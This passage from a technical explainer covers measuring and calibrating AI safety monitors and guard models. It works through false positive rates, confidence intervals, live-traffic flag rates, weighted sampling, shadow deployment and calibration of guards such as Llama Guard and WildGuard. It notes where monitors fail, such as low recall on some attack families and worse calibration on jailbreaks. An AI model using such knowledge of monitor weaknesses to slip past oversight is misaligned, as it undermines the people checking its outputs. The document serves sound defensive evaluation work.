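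The SAA scores were bunched just under the threshold. When Tehabsim and colleagues let the measured false positive rate rise from 5.4% to 7.6%, recall on the SAA family went from 11.4% to 100%. Reporting recall at two or three neighbouring false positive rates would reveal a jump like this.

A report should also give the false positive rate on fresh harmless items, since the rate used to set the threshold may not hold on other data. Tehabsim and colleagues set thresholds to give a 5% false positive rate on Dolly, a curated collection of instructions. On prompts from real users, MTK flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of the harmless ones, depending on the chat model. The kind of data was the main cause, because the gap remained when the team compared the 200 Dolly prompts used to set the threshold with equally small sets of real prompts. Resetting the thresholds on real prompts brought the false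 positive rate back near 5% but reduced MTK's average recall on Llama-2 from 96.5% to 57.0%.

Evaluation software can also introduce errors. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) describes public evaluation code that estimated error rates by interpolating between points on the ROC curve. For one detector at a threshold of 0.5, the code gave a false positive rate of 50.0%, while counting the flags gave 23 out of 1,500, or 1.5%. The error did not affect the area under the ROC curve, so checking that area would not have revealed the problem.

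### How many items a test needs

A monitor that flags none of *n* harmless items could still have an underlying false positive rate, *p*, above zero. The probability of seeing no flags is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, so 3/*n* is an approximate 95% upper bound on the rate. Showing that the rate is below 0.05% therefore takes about 6,000 harmless items with no flags. If one item is flagged, the bound rises to about 4.7/*n*, and showing the same limit takes roughly 9,500 items.

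Small test sets also limit which thresholds an evaluator can set. With 1,000 harmless items, the threshold for a 0.1% false positive rate depends on the score of one item. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) compares false positive rates before and after changes to the underlying model. It counts every rate as at least 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of harmless items, so that a test with no flags can't make the change look infinitely large.

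Large reported improvements often rest on only a few errors. Chu and colleagues report that TWGuard, their guard model for Taiwanese users, reduced the false positive rate by 94.9% compared with the best alternative, from about 3.9% to 0.2%. Their held-out data contain about 1,730 harmless prompts, so a rate of 0.2% means three or four false alarms at most. Three false alarms would be compatible with a true rate between about 0.06% and 0.5%. The improvement over 3.9% is clear, but TWGuard could still produce several times as many false alarms as a monitor with a rate of 0.1%.

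Recall needs an interval as well. A standard choice is the Wilson interval, which for an observed share *p̂* of *n* items is

(*p̂* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96 for 95%.

If a monitor catches 90 of 100 harmful items, the Wilson interval for its catch rate is roughly 83% to 94%. *SITO* (2026), an audit of a commercial text-safety service in English, Ukrainian and Surzhyk (a mixture of Ukrainian and Russian), uses Wilson intervals because the simpler normal approximation is unreliable at such sample sizes. The difference is clearest at the extremes. If a monitor catches all 100 items, the normal approximation gives an interval of exactly 100%, while the Wilson interval starts at about 96%.

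Reporting by category widens the intervals. If a monitor catches 18 of 20 harmful items in a category, the interval is about 70% to 97%, so 20 items are enough to identify a very poor monitor but too few to distinguish a good one from a mediocre one. Narrowing the interval to about two percentage points either side of 90% takes around 860 harmful items.

These formulas assume that the items are independent, but test sets often contain many versions of the same request. The 500 SAA prompts that Tehabsim and colleagues started with were all versions of one request, so they built another set with 850 different requests. MTK's recall on Llama-2 was 11.2% on that set, close to the original figure. This made the result more credible than another 500 versions of the same request could have. No interval accounts for kinds of attack that are missing from the test set.

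### What the flag rate reveals about live traffic

In live traffic nobody knows which exchanges are harmful. The service knows only how many the monitor flagged, and this flag rate mixes both kinds of flag:

flag rate = recall × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate)

Monitor B's flag rate is 0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.001 × 0.9999 = 0.00109, or about 1,090 flags a day. The false-alarm term can't exceed the total, so when harm is rare, the flag rate is effectively an upper limit on the false positive rate.

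The flag rate is a very poor measure of recall. If monitor B stopped detecting harm altogether, its flags would fall from about 1,090 a day to 1,000. If recall halved, they would fall by 45, but chance alone moves the daily count by about 33 in either direction. Extra flags from security students on a busy day could hide either change.

Rearranging the identity gives an estimate of the base rate, called the Rogan–Gladen correction:

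base rate = (flag rate − false positive rate) / (recall − false positive rate)

The correction gives the correct base rate for monitor B, 0.0001, when the inputs are exact. But if the evaluator believes the false positive rate is 0.11% when it is really 0.10%, the estimated base rate is negative. The correction is more useful where harm is common or the error rates are known very precisely.

Reviewers can easily calculate precision by reading all 1,090 flagged exchanges and finding the 90 harmful ones. Recall is harder to measure because the other ten harmful exchanges are among the 998,910 that monitor B did not flag, or about one in 100,000. A random sample of 10,000 of those would contain 0.1 harmful exchanges on average, and about nine in ten such samples would contain none. By the 3/*n* rule, a sample with none is compatible with up to about 300 missed harmful exchanges a day, so monitor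 B's recall could be as low as 23% (90 of 390).

Estimates from larger random samples still vary widely until the samples contain several harmful exchanges. *On the Importance of Adaptive Data Collection for Extremely Imbalanced Pairwise Tasks* (2020) gives an example of the same problem for rare false positives. If random samples contain one such error on average, about 37% of them contain none, so the estimate is zero, and about 26% contain at least two, so the estimate is at least double the true number.

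### Sampling weighted by another monitor's score

Reviewers find more missed harm if they look where it is likely to be. For example, *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) selects the 1,000 unmoderated posts on the social network Bluesky that are most similar to posts moderators had already labelled. This is a good way to collect examples of possible misses, but it can't show how many misses there are, because no other post could be selected.

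Weighted sampling gives every exchange some chance and corrects for the differences afterwards. Another monitor, E, scores the exchanges that monitor B let through, and higher scores make selection more likely. Reviewers label *m* draws, and the estimate is

missed harmful exchanges ≈ (1/*m*) × Σ *y*ᵢ / *p*ᵢ

where *y*ᵢ is 1 if draw *i* is harmful and 0 otherwise, and *p*ᵢ is the probability that a single draw selects that exchange. Dividing by *p*ᵢ makes an unlikely selection count for more, since it stands in for many similar exchanges that nobody reviewed. Recall is then the true positives divided by the sum of the true positives and the estimated misses.

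Suppose monitor E gives high scores to 2,000 of the 998,910 exchanges, including eight of the ten harmful ones. The evaluator makes 2,000 draws, half from the high-scoring group and half from everything else, so each high-scoring exchange has a 1 in 4,000 chance of being picked on each draw. Reviewers would find about four harmful exchanges in the sample, and the estimate would be 4 × 4,000 / 2,000 = 8 missed exchanges. Estimated recall is 90 / 98, or 92%, close to the true 90%. A simple random sample of 2,000 would almost certainly have contained no harmful exchanges.

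The estimate leaves out the two harmful exchanges that neither monitor detected. Reviewers have only a 0.2% chance of drawing one of them, and doing so would add about 997 to the estimate and reduce estimated recall to 8%. Over many repetitions the estimates would average the correct ten, but almost every one would be too optimistic or far too pessimistic. The usual formula for the interval doesn't account for this because it uses only the variation among the reviewed draws. In the typical sample it gives a standard error of 4, when the real one is about 45.

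If monitor E had missed all ten, the estimate would nearly always be zero missed exchanges, and recall would appear to be 100%. Finding no harm in 1,000 draws from the low-scoring group is still compatible with about 3,000 missed exchanges a day. Weighted sampling therefore mostly measures recall on harm that at least one of the two monitors can detect. Monitors E and B are less likely to miss the same harm if they work differently and have different training data.

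Pinterest has used this kind of sampling every day for over a year. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company estimates the share of views that go to forbidden content. Each item's weight is its number of views multiplied by a risk score plus a small constant, so that low-scoring items can still be drawn. Compared with weighting by views alone, using the risk score made the share of violations in the sample 6 to 11 times larger, depending on the policy.

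Favouring high scores too strongly makes the estimates worse. In a simulation with violations in 0.5% of items, weighting by the score narrowed the confidence interval by about 46%. Squaring the score narrowed it by roughly another 15%, but cut the effective sample size (the number of equally weighted items that would be about as informative) to 8% of the actual sample. Raising the score to the fourth power made the interval 2.9 times as wide as weighting by the plain score. The estimate can be right on average even if the weights are not accurate probabilities. However, *Low-Shot Validation* (2021) points out that the usual method for choosing the most efficient weights treats a model's scores as calibrated, and scores for rare categories often are not.

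Labelling errors can do more damage than badly chosen weights. Pinterest uses a language model to label its samples, and Dobi and colleagues calculate that when 0.1% of content is forbidden and the labeller wrongly marks 0.1% of allowed content, about half of the apparent violations are mistakes. In the example with monitor E, the same labeller would make one such mistake in the 1,000 low-scoring draws, which would add nearly 1,000 nonexistent misses to the estimate. Pinterest sends the positives with the most influence on an unusual estimate to policy experts, and any harmful label in the low-scoring group deserves the same review.

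Even a well-designed sample may contain too few violations to estimate recall precisely. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) describes an attempt to measure the recall of automated scanners by reviewing up to 25 flagged and 25 unflagged transcripts per benchmark. The team struggled to reach its target of 100 confirmed violations, and its recall estimates had wide confidence intervals.

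### Shadow deployment

In a shadow deployment, a new monitor scores live traffic, but the service acts only on the existing monitor's flags. Users notice nothing, and the operator can measure the new monitor's flag rate on real traffic before a bad threshold blocks anyone.

Cunningham and colleagues did this with the final system in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, which flagged 0.05% of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. Its false positive rate on that traffic was therefore at most about 0.05% by the flag-rate identity, whatever its recall. The team measured resistance to attacks separately, through red-teaming.

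Their results also show why a public test set is a poor substitute for live traffic. They set the thresholds of two earlier systems to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. On live traffic at the same thresholds, one system refused 0.073% and the other 0.038%. WildChat overstated both rates, but the Dolly prompts in the study by Tehabsim and colleagues understated the rates in that study, so an operator who doesn't know the direction of the error can't correct for it.

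Shadow deployment also lets reviewers compare two monitors' recall by labeling only the exchanges that at least one of them flagged. Because both monitors score the same exchanges, the total number of harmful ones is the same for both, even though it is unknown. If reviewers confirm 90 true positives from the old monitor and 99 from the new one, the new monitor's recall is 10% higher in relative terms, whether that means a rise from 90% to 99% or from 30% to 33%.

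Flags in a shadow deployment have no effect, so users cannot react to them. The results therefore don't show how frustrated customers or attackers would rephrase a blocked request.

### Noticing a change with few labels

A monitor that performed well at launch may get worse, and detecting this requires a continuing supply of labels. Pinterest labels between 10,000 and 100,000 items a day for three of its policies and can typically detect week-to-week changes of 5% to 6.5% in the amount of forbidden content. Other services can't apply those figures to their own monitoring, because Pinterest keeps the underlying rates confidential.

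Cao (2026), in *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring*, studies how quickly anyone can detect that a model's error rate has risen above a tolerated level, τ, when only a fraction *b* of cases can normally be labelled. If the choice of what to label depends only on earlier labels, the worst-case delay, counted in cases, is at least approximately

log *A* / *h*(*r*) + 1/*b*

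The number *A* sets how strictly the method controls false alarms about a change, and *h*(*r*) measures how easy it is to tell the new error rate, *r*, from τ. The term 1/*b* is the time spent waiting for a label. If one case in every 100 is labeled, a change that happens just after a label can't be detected during the next 99 cases.

Inputs can be observed without labels, so a sudden change in them can prompt extra labelling and remove most of the wait. But inputs often change without raising the error rate. In one of Cao's experiments, inputs from Washington, DC, and South Dakota differed by similar amounts from the Californian income data used to build the model. The model's error rate fell from 17.1% to 14.9% in Washington, DC, but rose to 27.8% in South Dakota. A harmless shift can make the method request nearly every label, and a rise in errors without a change in inputs won't trigger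 it. Cao therefore combines it with a schedule based on past labels.

For missed harm, rarity is a bigger obstacle than waiting. Suppose the service tolerates ten missed exchanges per million and the rate doubles to twenty. Then *h*(*r*) is about 0.0000039. With *A* set at 100 million, which limits the chance of a false alarm on the first day to 1%, log *A* / *h*(*r*) is about 4.8 million exchanges. The service would need nearly five days to detect the doubling, even if reviewers labelled every exchange.

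## What a score or a flag says about real traffic

Recall and the false positive rate measure how often a monitor flags items already known to be harmful and harmless, respectively. A reviewer who opens a flagged exchange wants to know how likely it is to be harmful. That probability is the precision, and it depends on the base rate as well as on the monitor.

### From a flag to a probability

The calculation is simplest in odds, the number of harmful items for each harmless one. A base rate of 1 in 10,000 means odds of 1 to 9,999. Harmful items with a flag make up (base rate × recall) of all traffic, and harmless items with a flag make up ((1 − base rate) × false positive rate). Dividing the first by the second gives Bayes' rule in its odds form:

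odds after a flag = [base rate / (1 − base rate)] × [recall / false positive rate]

The first bracket is the prior odds, before the monitor has run. The second is the likelihood ratio, or how many times more likely the monitor is to flag a harmful item than a harmless one. Precision is the resulting odds divided by one plus those odds.

Monitor A has a likelihood ratio of 0.9 / 0.05 = 18. Its flag raises the odds from 1 to 9,999 to 18 to 9,999, so the flag is right 0.18% of the time. Monitor B has a ratio of 0.9 / 0.001 = 900, and its flag is right about 8% of the time. Perfect recall would raise B's ratio only to 1,000 and its precision to 9%. For a flag to be right half the time, the ratio has to reach about 10,000. At 90% recall, that means no more than about 90 false alarms a day.

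The same rule applies to exchanges that the monitor doesn't flag, with (1 − recall) / (1 − false positive rate) as the ratio. This ratio is about 0.1 for both monitors, so an unflagged exchange has about a 1 in 100,000 chance of being harmful whichever monitor checked it, even though monitor B's flags are far stronger evidence of harm than monitor A's.

The error rates that Hu reports for four guard models give much lower ratios than monitor B's:

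| Guard | Likelihood ratio | Precision, half of items harmful | Precision, 1 in 10,000 harmful |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 13.6 | 93% | 0.14% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 13.1 | 93% | 0.13% |
| WildGuard 7B | 6.8 | 87% | 0.07% |
| Aegis 7B | 4.5 | 82% | 0.04% |

WildGuard missed the fewest harmful items of the four, but its flag is only half as strong a sign of harm as one from Llama Guard 3, because it flagged nearly three times as many harmless items. The figures in the last column are probably too pessimistic for an ordinary service, since some of the benchmark's harmless items were chosen to sound dangerous. For this reason, *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026), a paper on testing defences against deception, recommends calculating precision from harmless traffic like the service's own.

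That paper also recommends reporting precision over a range of plausible base rates, because operators rarely know the true one. In one example, a defence stops 90% of attacks and interferes with 1% of harmless interactions. When 1% of interactions are attacks, 47.6% of its interventions are correct. If attacks are ten times rarer, precision falls to about 8%, and restoring the original precision requires a false positive rate ten times lower.

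*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) reports the same effect for a detector with a respectable ROC area of 0.879. When 2% of cases are attacks, its precision is 7.6%, or about 12 false alerts for every true one. When 0.1% are attacks, precision falls to 0.4%. Both precision figures correspond to a likelihood ratio of about 4. The mix of harmless cases mattered as much as the base rate, because the detector flagged hard negatives more often than ordinary tasks.

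A weak likelihood ratio also distorts benchmark results. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) reports that its automated evaluator misses 16.4% of hazardous responses and flags 37.9% of safe ones, which gives a likelihood ratio of 2.2. If 10% of a system's responses were hazardous, this evaluator would flag about 42% of all responses, and only about one in five flags would be correct. The benchmark therefore grades systems against a common reference and includes a warning against treating the absolute rates as precise.

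A service's overall precision can also hide large differences between kinds of traffic. Suppose 10,000 of the day's exchanges are about computer security and contain 50 of the 100 harmful ones. If monitor B's error rates were the same everywhere, 82% of its flags on security exchanges would be right, compared with 4% elsewhere. But security traffic also has more hard negatives, so B's false positive rate may be higher there. If it were 1% instead of 0.1%, precision on security exchanges would drop to 31%, which is still high enough to make these flags worth reviewing first.

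### Calibration and how to measure it

A flag doesn't distinguish an item just above the threshold from one far above it. A score could be more informative if it were calibrated, meaning that each score roughly matched the proportion of items with that score that were harmful. For example, about 80% of the items scored 0.8 would be harmful.

A reliability diagram checks this by sorting items into bins by score and plotting the share of harmful items in each bin against the bin's average score. Points on the diagonal mean perfect calibration. The table gives the points for a hypothetical monitor F on 1,000 items, half of them harmful. For simplicity, all items in a bin have the same score.

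| Score | Items | Harmful | Share harmful | Gap |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.05 | 400 | 48 | 12% | 7 points |
| 0.30 | 100 | 42 | 42% | 12 points |
| 0.70 | 100 | 58 | 58% | 12 points |
| 0.95 | 400 | 352 | 88% | 7 points |

Monitor F is overconfident: its scores are closer to 0 and 1 than the results justify. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of items in each bin:

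ECE = Σ (items in bin / all items) × |share harmful − average score|

The weighted average here is 0.4 × 7 + 0.1 × 12 + 0.1 × 12 + 0.4 × 7 = 8 percentage points, usually written as 8%.

Studies of guard models often use a slightly different version of ECE, which compares the monitor's confidence in its verdicts with the share of verdicts that are right. Scores of 0.05 and 0.95 both count as 95% confidence. Monitor F gets 8% either way, but the two versions can give different results. Suppose a monitor scores half of all items at 0.9 and the other half at 0.1, and that 80% of the first half and none of the second half are harmful. Its confidence is always 90%, and 90% of its verdicts are right, so its ECE by confidence is zero, although both scores are ten percentage points too high as probabilities of harm.

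Small bins inflate ECE. Even with a perfectly calibrated monitor, the harmful share among ten items scored 0.8 would differ from 80% by nearly ten percentage points on average, by chance alone.

A useless monitor can also have an ECE of zero. If half the items in a test set are harmful, a monitor that scores every item 0.5 is perfectly calibrated but can't separate harmful items from harmless ones. The Brier score penalises this because it averages the squared difference between each item's score and its true label, which is 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless. For an item scored 0.9, the squared difference is 0.01 if the item is harmful and 0.81 if it isn't. Lower Brier scores are better, and the useless monitor has 0.25 while monitor F has 0.14.

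On real traffic, the Brier score, like accuracy, can favor a monitor that catches nothing. A monitor that gave every exchange in the running example a score of 0.0001 would catch no harmful exchanges and have a Brier score of about 0.0001. Monitor B catches 90 harmful exchanges, but with its verdicts counted as 1 and 0, its Brier score would be 0.001, ten times worse.

### Correcting for a different base rate

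Calibration depends on the mix of items in the test set. If a monitor is perfectly calibrated on a set that is half harmful, a score of 0.9 means the odds that an exchange is harmful are 9 to 1. The prior odds in that set were even, so the score has a likelihood ratio of 9. In a service where the prior odds are 1 to 9,999, the same score means odds of 9 to 9,999, or a probability of about 0.09%.

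The general correction divides out the old prior odds and multiplies by the new ones:

corrected odds = [score / (1 − score)] × [new prior odds / test prior odds]

On the logit scale, this adds the same constant to every score. Moving from a half-harmful test set to the example service subtracts 9.2. The order of the scores stays the same, but an exchange is now more likely harmful than not only if its original score is above 0.9999. Hardly any test set is large enough to check calibration at scores that high. By the 3/*n* rule, it would take about 30,000 items at that score, all of them harmful.

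The formula assumes that harmful items have the same spread of scores in the test set as in traffic, and that harmless items do too. Only the proportions of harmful and harmless items may differ. Tehabsim and colleagues found that MTK's false positive rate jumped on real users' prompts, which breaks this assumption for harmless items. At the intended rate of 5%, MTK's recall on Llama-2 would give a likelihood ratio of 19. On ToxicChat, one of the collections of real prompts, the rate was 23.6%, so the ratio was really about 4. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, an operator who trusted the ratio of 19 would expect nearly five times the true precision.

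The error can go the other way if the test set is full of hard negatives and the traffic is not. Scores from a shadow deployment can largely correct the error for harmless requests, since nearly all live traffic is harmless and needs few labels. There is no comparable fix for harmful requests, so the operator has to hope that those in the test set resemble the ones real users send.

### Calibration of guard models

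In *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) measured the ECE of nine open guard models on twelve public benchmarks. They took each guard's confidence from the probabilities of its two possible verdict words. The lowest average ECE was 14.4% for classifying prompts (WildGuard) and 11.4% for classifying responses (MD-Judge), both above the 10% level beyond which they consider calibration poor.

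The classifiers were usually overconfident. Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard made most of their predictions with 90% to 100% confidence. Liu and colleagues list MD-Judge and the two versions of Aegis they tested as exceptions.

A single guard's ECE also varied widely with the data. WildGuard's was 4.4% on one set of prompts and 33.8% on another. Llama Guard's ranged from 10.5% on responses written by Llama 2 to 49.4% on those written by Solar. The two Llama Guard figures come from only 69 and 45 responses, spread over 15 bins, so chance probably accounts for part of the difference.

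Jailbreaks made calibration worse, mainly for prompts. On a set of jailbreak attempts, ECE averaged 50.8% for prompts, across the six guards that classify them, and 20.3% for responses, across all nine guards. The paper's average for prompts, 54.0%, seems to leave out WildGuard. Liu and colleagues suggest that jailbreaks change prompts more than responses, which would be a reason to rely on response scores when the prompt looks strange.

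They also highlight that WildGuard had an F1 of 92.8% on these prompts but an ECE of 34.9%. If both figures describe the same verdicts, overconfidence can account for at most 13.4 points of the ECE, because an F1 of 92.8% requires at least 86.6% of verdicts to be right and confidence can't exceed 100%. The rest must come from verdicts that were right more often than WildGuard's confidence implied.

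### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling corrects overconfidence by dividing every logit by one number, the temperature *T*. A temperature above 1 moves the probabilities towards 0.5, and one below 1 moves them away from it.

Suppose a monitor is 99% confident in all its verdicts but only 80% of them are right.

1. A confidence of 0.99 has a logit of 4.6.
2. The evaluator takes a set of labelled items and tries different values of *T*. For each one, they work out the average of −log(probability given to the correct label), which punishes confident mistakes heavily.
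3. With *T* = 1, the average is 0.93. It is lowest, at 0.50, when *T* is 3.3.
4. The new logit is 4.6 / 3.3 = 1.4, which is a confidence of 0.80.

Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same positive number, which doesn't change their order or move any of them across zero. It therefore leaves the ROC curve and every verdict at the 0.5 threshold unchanged. It also can't correct for a new base rate, because that requires adding a constant to each logit.

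How well temperature scaling works depends on the labelled items used to fit it. Liu and colleagues had no separate validation data for most benchmarks, so they fitted each guard's temperature on XSTest and used it everywhere. Llama Guard's ECE fell from 20.5% to 9.4% on XSTest, but its average ECE on the other six sets of prompts fell only from 29.8% to 29.1%. Temperature scaling did somewhat better on responses, where it lowered the average ECE for eight of the nine guards, usually by only a few points.

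### Contextual calibration

Contextual calibration needs no labelled data. The evaluator gives the guard an input with no content, such as a single space, and treats the output as a measure of the guard's built-in bias. Llama Guard assigned a single space a probability of 75.5% for "safe" and 24.5% for "unsafe". The evaluator then divides the guard's later probabilities for each label by the matching figure. If Llama Guard scores a prompt at 0.30 for "unsafe", the division gives 0.30 / 0.245 = 1.22 for "unsafe" and 0.70 / 0.755 = 0.93 for "safe". Rescaling the two results to add up to one gives 0.57 for "unsafe", which changes the verdict from "safe" to "unsafe".

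In effect, the method lowers the threshold on the original score from 0.5 to 0.245. The change is much larger for WildGuard, which assigned 99.5% probability to "safe" for the same input. Its effective threshold falls to 0.005, and a prompt it originally scored at 0.02 now scores 0.80.

| Guard | Prompts, original ECE | With temperature | With context | Responses, original ECE | With temperature | With context |
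|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama Guard | 28.5% | 26.3% | 25.8% | 22.7% | 19.4% | 19.1% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 22.9% | 22.2% | 20.0% | 23.2% | 20.5% | 30.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 16.1% | 16.1% | 15.4% | 24.0% | 22.0% | 30.6% |
| WildGuard | 14.4% | 14.0% | 24.1% | 18.8% | 18.3% | 20.8% |
| MD-Judge | – | – | – | 11.4% | 14.5% | 33.3% |

Liu and colleagues conclude that contextual calibration works better for prompts and temperature scaling for responses. The conclusion about prompts depends on two of the seven prompt sets, which contain only harmful items. Making a guard more inclined to answer "unsafe" will improve its score on those sets. With contextual calibration, WildGuard's ECE fell from 4.4% to 0.2% and from 6.3% to 0.1% on the two sets, but it rose from 19.8% to 39.0% on ToxicChat, where 13% of the prompts are harmful. Without the two all-harmful sets, contextual calibration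 makes average ECE slightly worse for both Llama Guard 2 and Llama Guard 3.

One version of Aegis supports this explanation because it has the opposite bias. When the input was just a space, it gave "safe" a probability of only 29.4%, so the correction made it less likely to answer "unsafe". Its ECE rose from 50.5% to 58.7% on one of the all-harmful sets and fell by nearly half on a set where under a third of the prompts are harmful.

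Contextual calibration is risky for a service where harm is rare. Like the base-rate correction, it adds a constant to the logit, but it derives that constant from the guard's output on an empty prompt, regardless of the traffic. For WildGuard it adds 5.3, whereas the example service needs to subtract 9.2 from scores calibrated on a balanced test set.

On the jailbreak prompts, contextual calibration reduced the average expected calibration error (ECE) from 50.8% to 43.9%, and temperature scaling reduced it only to 49.1%. Both errors are still far too large to treat the scores on these prompts as probabilities.

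### Safety-Flag's results for harmful and harmless items

The general-purpose models in Safety-Flag were overconfident too. On average, their confidence was 94% and their accuracy was 74%. The table gives ECE for all items, for the harmful and harmless halves separately, and for all items after temperature scaling.

| Model | All items | Harmful items | Harmless items | Fitted temperature | After scaling |
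|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 12.6% | 8.0% | 17.2% | 5.9 | 3.8% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 12.7% | 31.0% | 6.3% | 2.7 | 4.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 16.8% | 7.3% | 26.4% | 6.2 | 3.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19.5% | 25.0% | 13.9% | 8.1 | 5.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 19.7% | 8.5% | 32.2% | 5.7 | 3.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36.8% | 3.0% | 73.0% | 9.0 | 11.8% |

In Hu's study, temperature scaling cut ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6, far more than in the study by Liu and colleagues. The two studies used different models and fitted the temperature differently. Hu fitted each temperature on half of the pooled items and tested it on the other half, so both halves came from the same seven benchmarks. Liu and colleagues also capped the temperature at 5, and five of Hu's six models needed a higher one. An operator who fits a temperature on a public benchmark and applies it to live traffic is closer to the situation of Liu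 and colleagues, and should expect the smaller improvement.

The separate columns for harmful and harmless items show where a model makes its confident mistakes, but they don't measure calibration in the strict sense. Hu describes Llama-3.1-8B as almost perfectly calibrated on harmful items, with an ECE of 3.0%, but this model flags nearly everything with high confidence, which is right whenever the item is harmful. A perfectly calibrated monitor would do badly in both columns. Of 100 items that it scores at 0.8, 80 are harmful and 20 are harmless. It flags all 100, so its 80% confidence differs from its accuracy by 20 points on the harmful items, where every flag is right, and by 80 points on the harmless ones, where every flag is wrong.

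The harmless column can be used to estimate ECE on real traffic. When 99.99% of traffic is harmless, ECE on the traffic is almost the same as ECE on harmless items, provided those items resemble the traffic. Gemma-2-9B has a lower ECE than Qwen2.5-7B on the balanced benchmark, but on mostly harmless traffic Qwen2.5-7B would probably have the lower one, by about 14% to 26%. OLMo-2-7B would have the lowest ECE on that traffic, mostly because it rarely flags anything. It also missed 54% of the harmful items, but such misses would barely affect ECE when so little of the traffic is harmful.

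On average, the dedicated guards were better calibrated than the general-purpose models. Their ECE ranged from 7.6% for Aegis to 17.8% for ShieldGemma, compared with an average of 20.5% for the general-purpose models on the same six benchmarks. On benchmarks that didn't overlap with a guard's training data, the guards averaged 13%.

### Monitors that give only a verdict

An operator who knows the monitor's recall and false positive rate can still turn a bare verdict into a probability. For Monitor B, a "harmful" verdict means an 8% probability that the content is harmful, and a "safe" verdict means 0.001%. But every flag has the same probability, so reviewers have no basis for choosing which of the 1,090 to read first.

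The simplest remedy is to prompt the model for a confidence rating along with its verdict. Hu did this with six models, using a scale from 1 to 10. The ratings were better calibrated than the token probabilities for all six, with an ECE of 10.5% against 16.8% for Gemma-2-9B and 18.9% against 36.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. For some models, such as GPT-5.4 mini, ratings are the only option because the token probabilities aren't available.

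But token probabilities ranked the verdicts better. When Hu sorted each model's verdicts from most to least confident, token probabilities placed more of the errors near the bottom for every model. Stated confidence, with only ten levels, is also too coarse for a low false alarm rate. If a model's stated confidence is 10 for 2% of harmless exchanges, any threshold that flags anything will flag at least that 2%. Asking the same question five times and counting how often the answers agreed was no better than stated confidence for any model, though it tied for OLMo-2-7B, and it requires running the model five times.

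Another approach is to train a second model to predict, from the text and the first monitor's verdict, whether that verdict is right. Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (*CorrectGuard*, 2026) developed this at Microsoft for services whose privacy rules prevent anyone from reading the traffic. They trained the second model on public data sets with known labels and tested it on 13 of them, leaving each one out of training when they tested on it.

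The best versions prompted GPT-5.4 with ten labelled examples. The baseline is to trust every verdict, which is right as often as the monitor itself:

| Monitor | Its own accuracy | Accuracy of the best second model |
|---|---:|---:|
| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 58% | 84.0% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 68% | 78.9% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 69% | 82.7% |

Because there are only two possible verdicts, predicting that one is wrong is the same as giving the other. The second model is therefore another monitor that is also given the first one's answer, and much of the gain may come from GPT-5.4 being more capable than the guards. The GPT-5.4 versions did not improve Granite Guardian's results on OpenOrca, which is the only data set made up entirely of harmless instructions and so the one most like ordinary traffic.

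GPT-5.4 returned only "correct" or "incorrect", so the team trained smaller models to produce probabilities. These probabilities were poorly calibrated on unfamiliar data, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 20.6% at best, but they were more useful for ranking verdicts. If an operator accepts only the verdicts rated most likely to be right, and tolerates errors in 10% of those, the best rankings keep between 23.8% and 36.1% of all verdicts. Among all verdicts, between 33% and 44% were wrong.

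In a stricter setting, where privacy rules also hide the text from other models, the second model received only a scrambled numerical representation of it. At the same 10% error rate, it kept 14.4% of verdicts for gpt-oss-safeguard and under 2% for the other two monitors.

Faulkner and colleagues advise against reading the probabilities as estimates of accuracy in production, and the base rate is another reason not to. About 99.9% of monitor B's verdicts on the example service are already right, so a 10% error rate would be a poor result there. A second model would be more useful on B's flags alone, since 92% of those are wrong. The published results don't show how well the ranking works on flags alone.

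### Comparing scores from two monitors

Scores of 0.9 from two monitors may be very different evidence, even if both monitors are calibrated. Suppose developers calibrated the first on data that was half harmful and the second on data that was 5% harmful. A score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1. The prior odds for the first monitor were even, so its score has a likelihood ratio of 9. The prior odds for the second were 1 to 19, so its ratio is 171. One score may also cover the response so far and the other the rest of it, or the monitors may follow policies that define harmful content differently.

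Two monitors can both be calibrated on the same traffic and still give one exchange different scores, such as 0.02 and 0.30, so calibration alone doesn't show which score to believe. The scores can differ because each is the average rate of harm among all the exchanges that look alike to that monitor, and the two monitors group exchanges differently.

ECE figures from different studies are also hard to compare. Liu and colleagues used 15 bins and Hu used 10, and their test sets had different items and different shares of harmful content. The two studies reported similar ECEs for Llama Guard 3 on prompts, 16.1% and 15.5%, but the similarity is partly luck.

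An operator can compare scores from different monitors by how unusual each score is among harmless traffic. If 0.1% of harmless exchanges score above 0.97 on one monitor and above a logit of 3 on another, thresholds at those two points produce the same number of false alarms. Flags at those thresholds can still differ in how strongly they indicate harm. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, monitor C from the earlier example catches 20% of harmful exchanges and monitor D catches 70%, so their likelihood ratios are 200 and 700, and their flags are right 2% and 6.5% of the time. To measure that difference, the operator needs labeled harmful exchanges scored by both monitors. Even then, the operator can multiply the two ratios for an exchange that both monitors flag only if the monitors make their mistakes independently.

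## Choosing the threshold and the response to a flag

Even with a perfectly calibrated score, the operator still has to decide which scores to act on. An exchange with a 1% chance of being harmful is almost certainly harmless, but the service might still want to stop it if the possible harm is bad enough. Some methods for choosing a threshold require the operator to quantify how bad each kind of error is, while others need only a sample of scored items.

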